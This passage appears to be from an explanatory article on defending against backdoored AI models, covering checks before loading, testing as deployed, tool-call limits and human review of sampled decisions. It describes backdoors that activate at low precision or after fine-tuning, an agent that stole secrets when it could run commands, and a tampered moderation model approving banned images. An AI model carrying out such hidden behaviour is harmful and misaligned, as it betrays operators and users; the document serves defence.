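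Before loading the model, the user can run a scanner, choose safetensors over pickle, update the loading software and leave repository code turned off. If the model needs its own code, someone should read that code before it runs. The chat template is usually short enough to compare with the one in the original release. It is also sensible to load an unfamiliar model first on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data.

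Testers should run the model as it will be deployed. A test at full precision can miss a backdoor that appears at 4 bits, and a test without tools would have missed the agent that stole secrets only when it could run commands. Testers can also give the model fake passwords and watch for any attempt to send them elsewhere. Developers who fine-tune a model should test it again, since some backdoors become active only after fine-tuning.

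Once the model is in use, limiting what it can reach is the most dependable protection, because the limits work even if every earlier check missed the backdoor. Tanveer notes that a model only writes a request to use a tool, and that other software carries it out or rejects it. That software can reject commands the task doesn't need, block connections to unapproved addresses, and require a person's approval before sending data or spending money. The agent also shouldn't have access to passwords it doesn't need.

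Such limits don't prevent harm that comes from the model's answer itself, as when a tampered moderation model approves a banned image. An operator can reduce this risk by having people or an unrelated model check a random sample of the model's decisions. A backdoor planted in one model is unlikely to affect an unrelated one, but a random sample may contain few or no images with the trigger that activates the backdoor.
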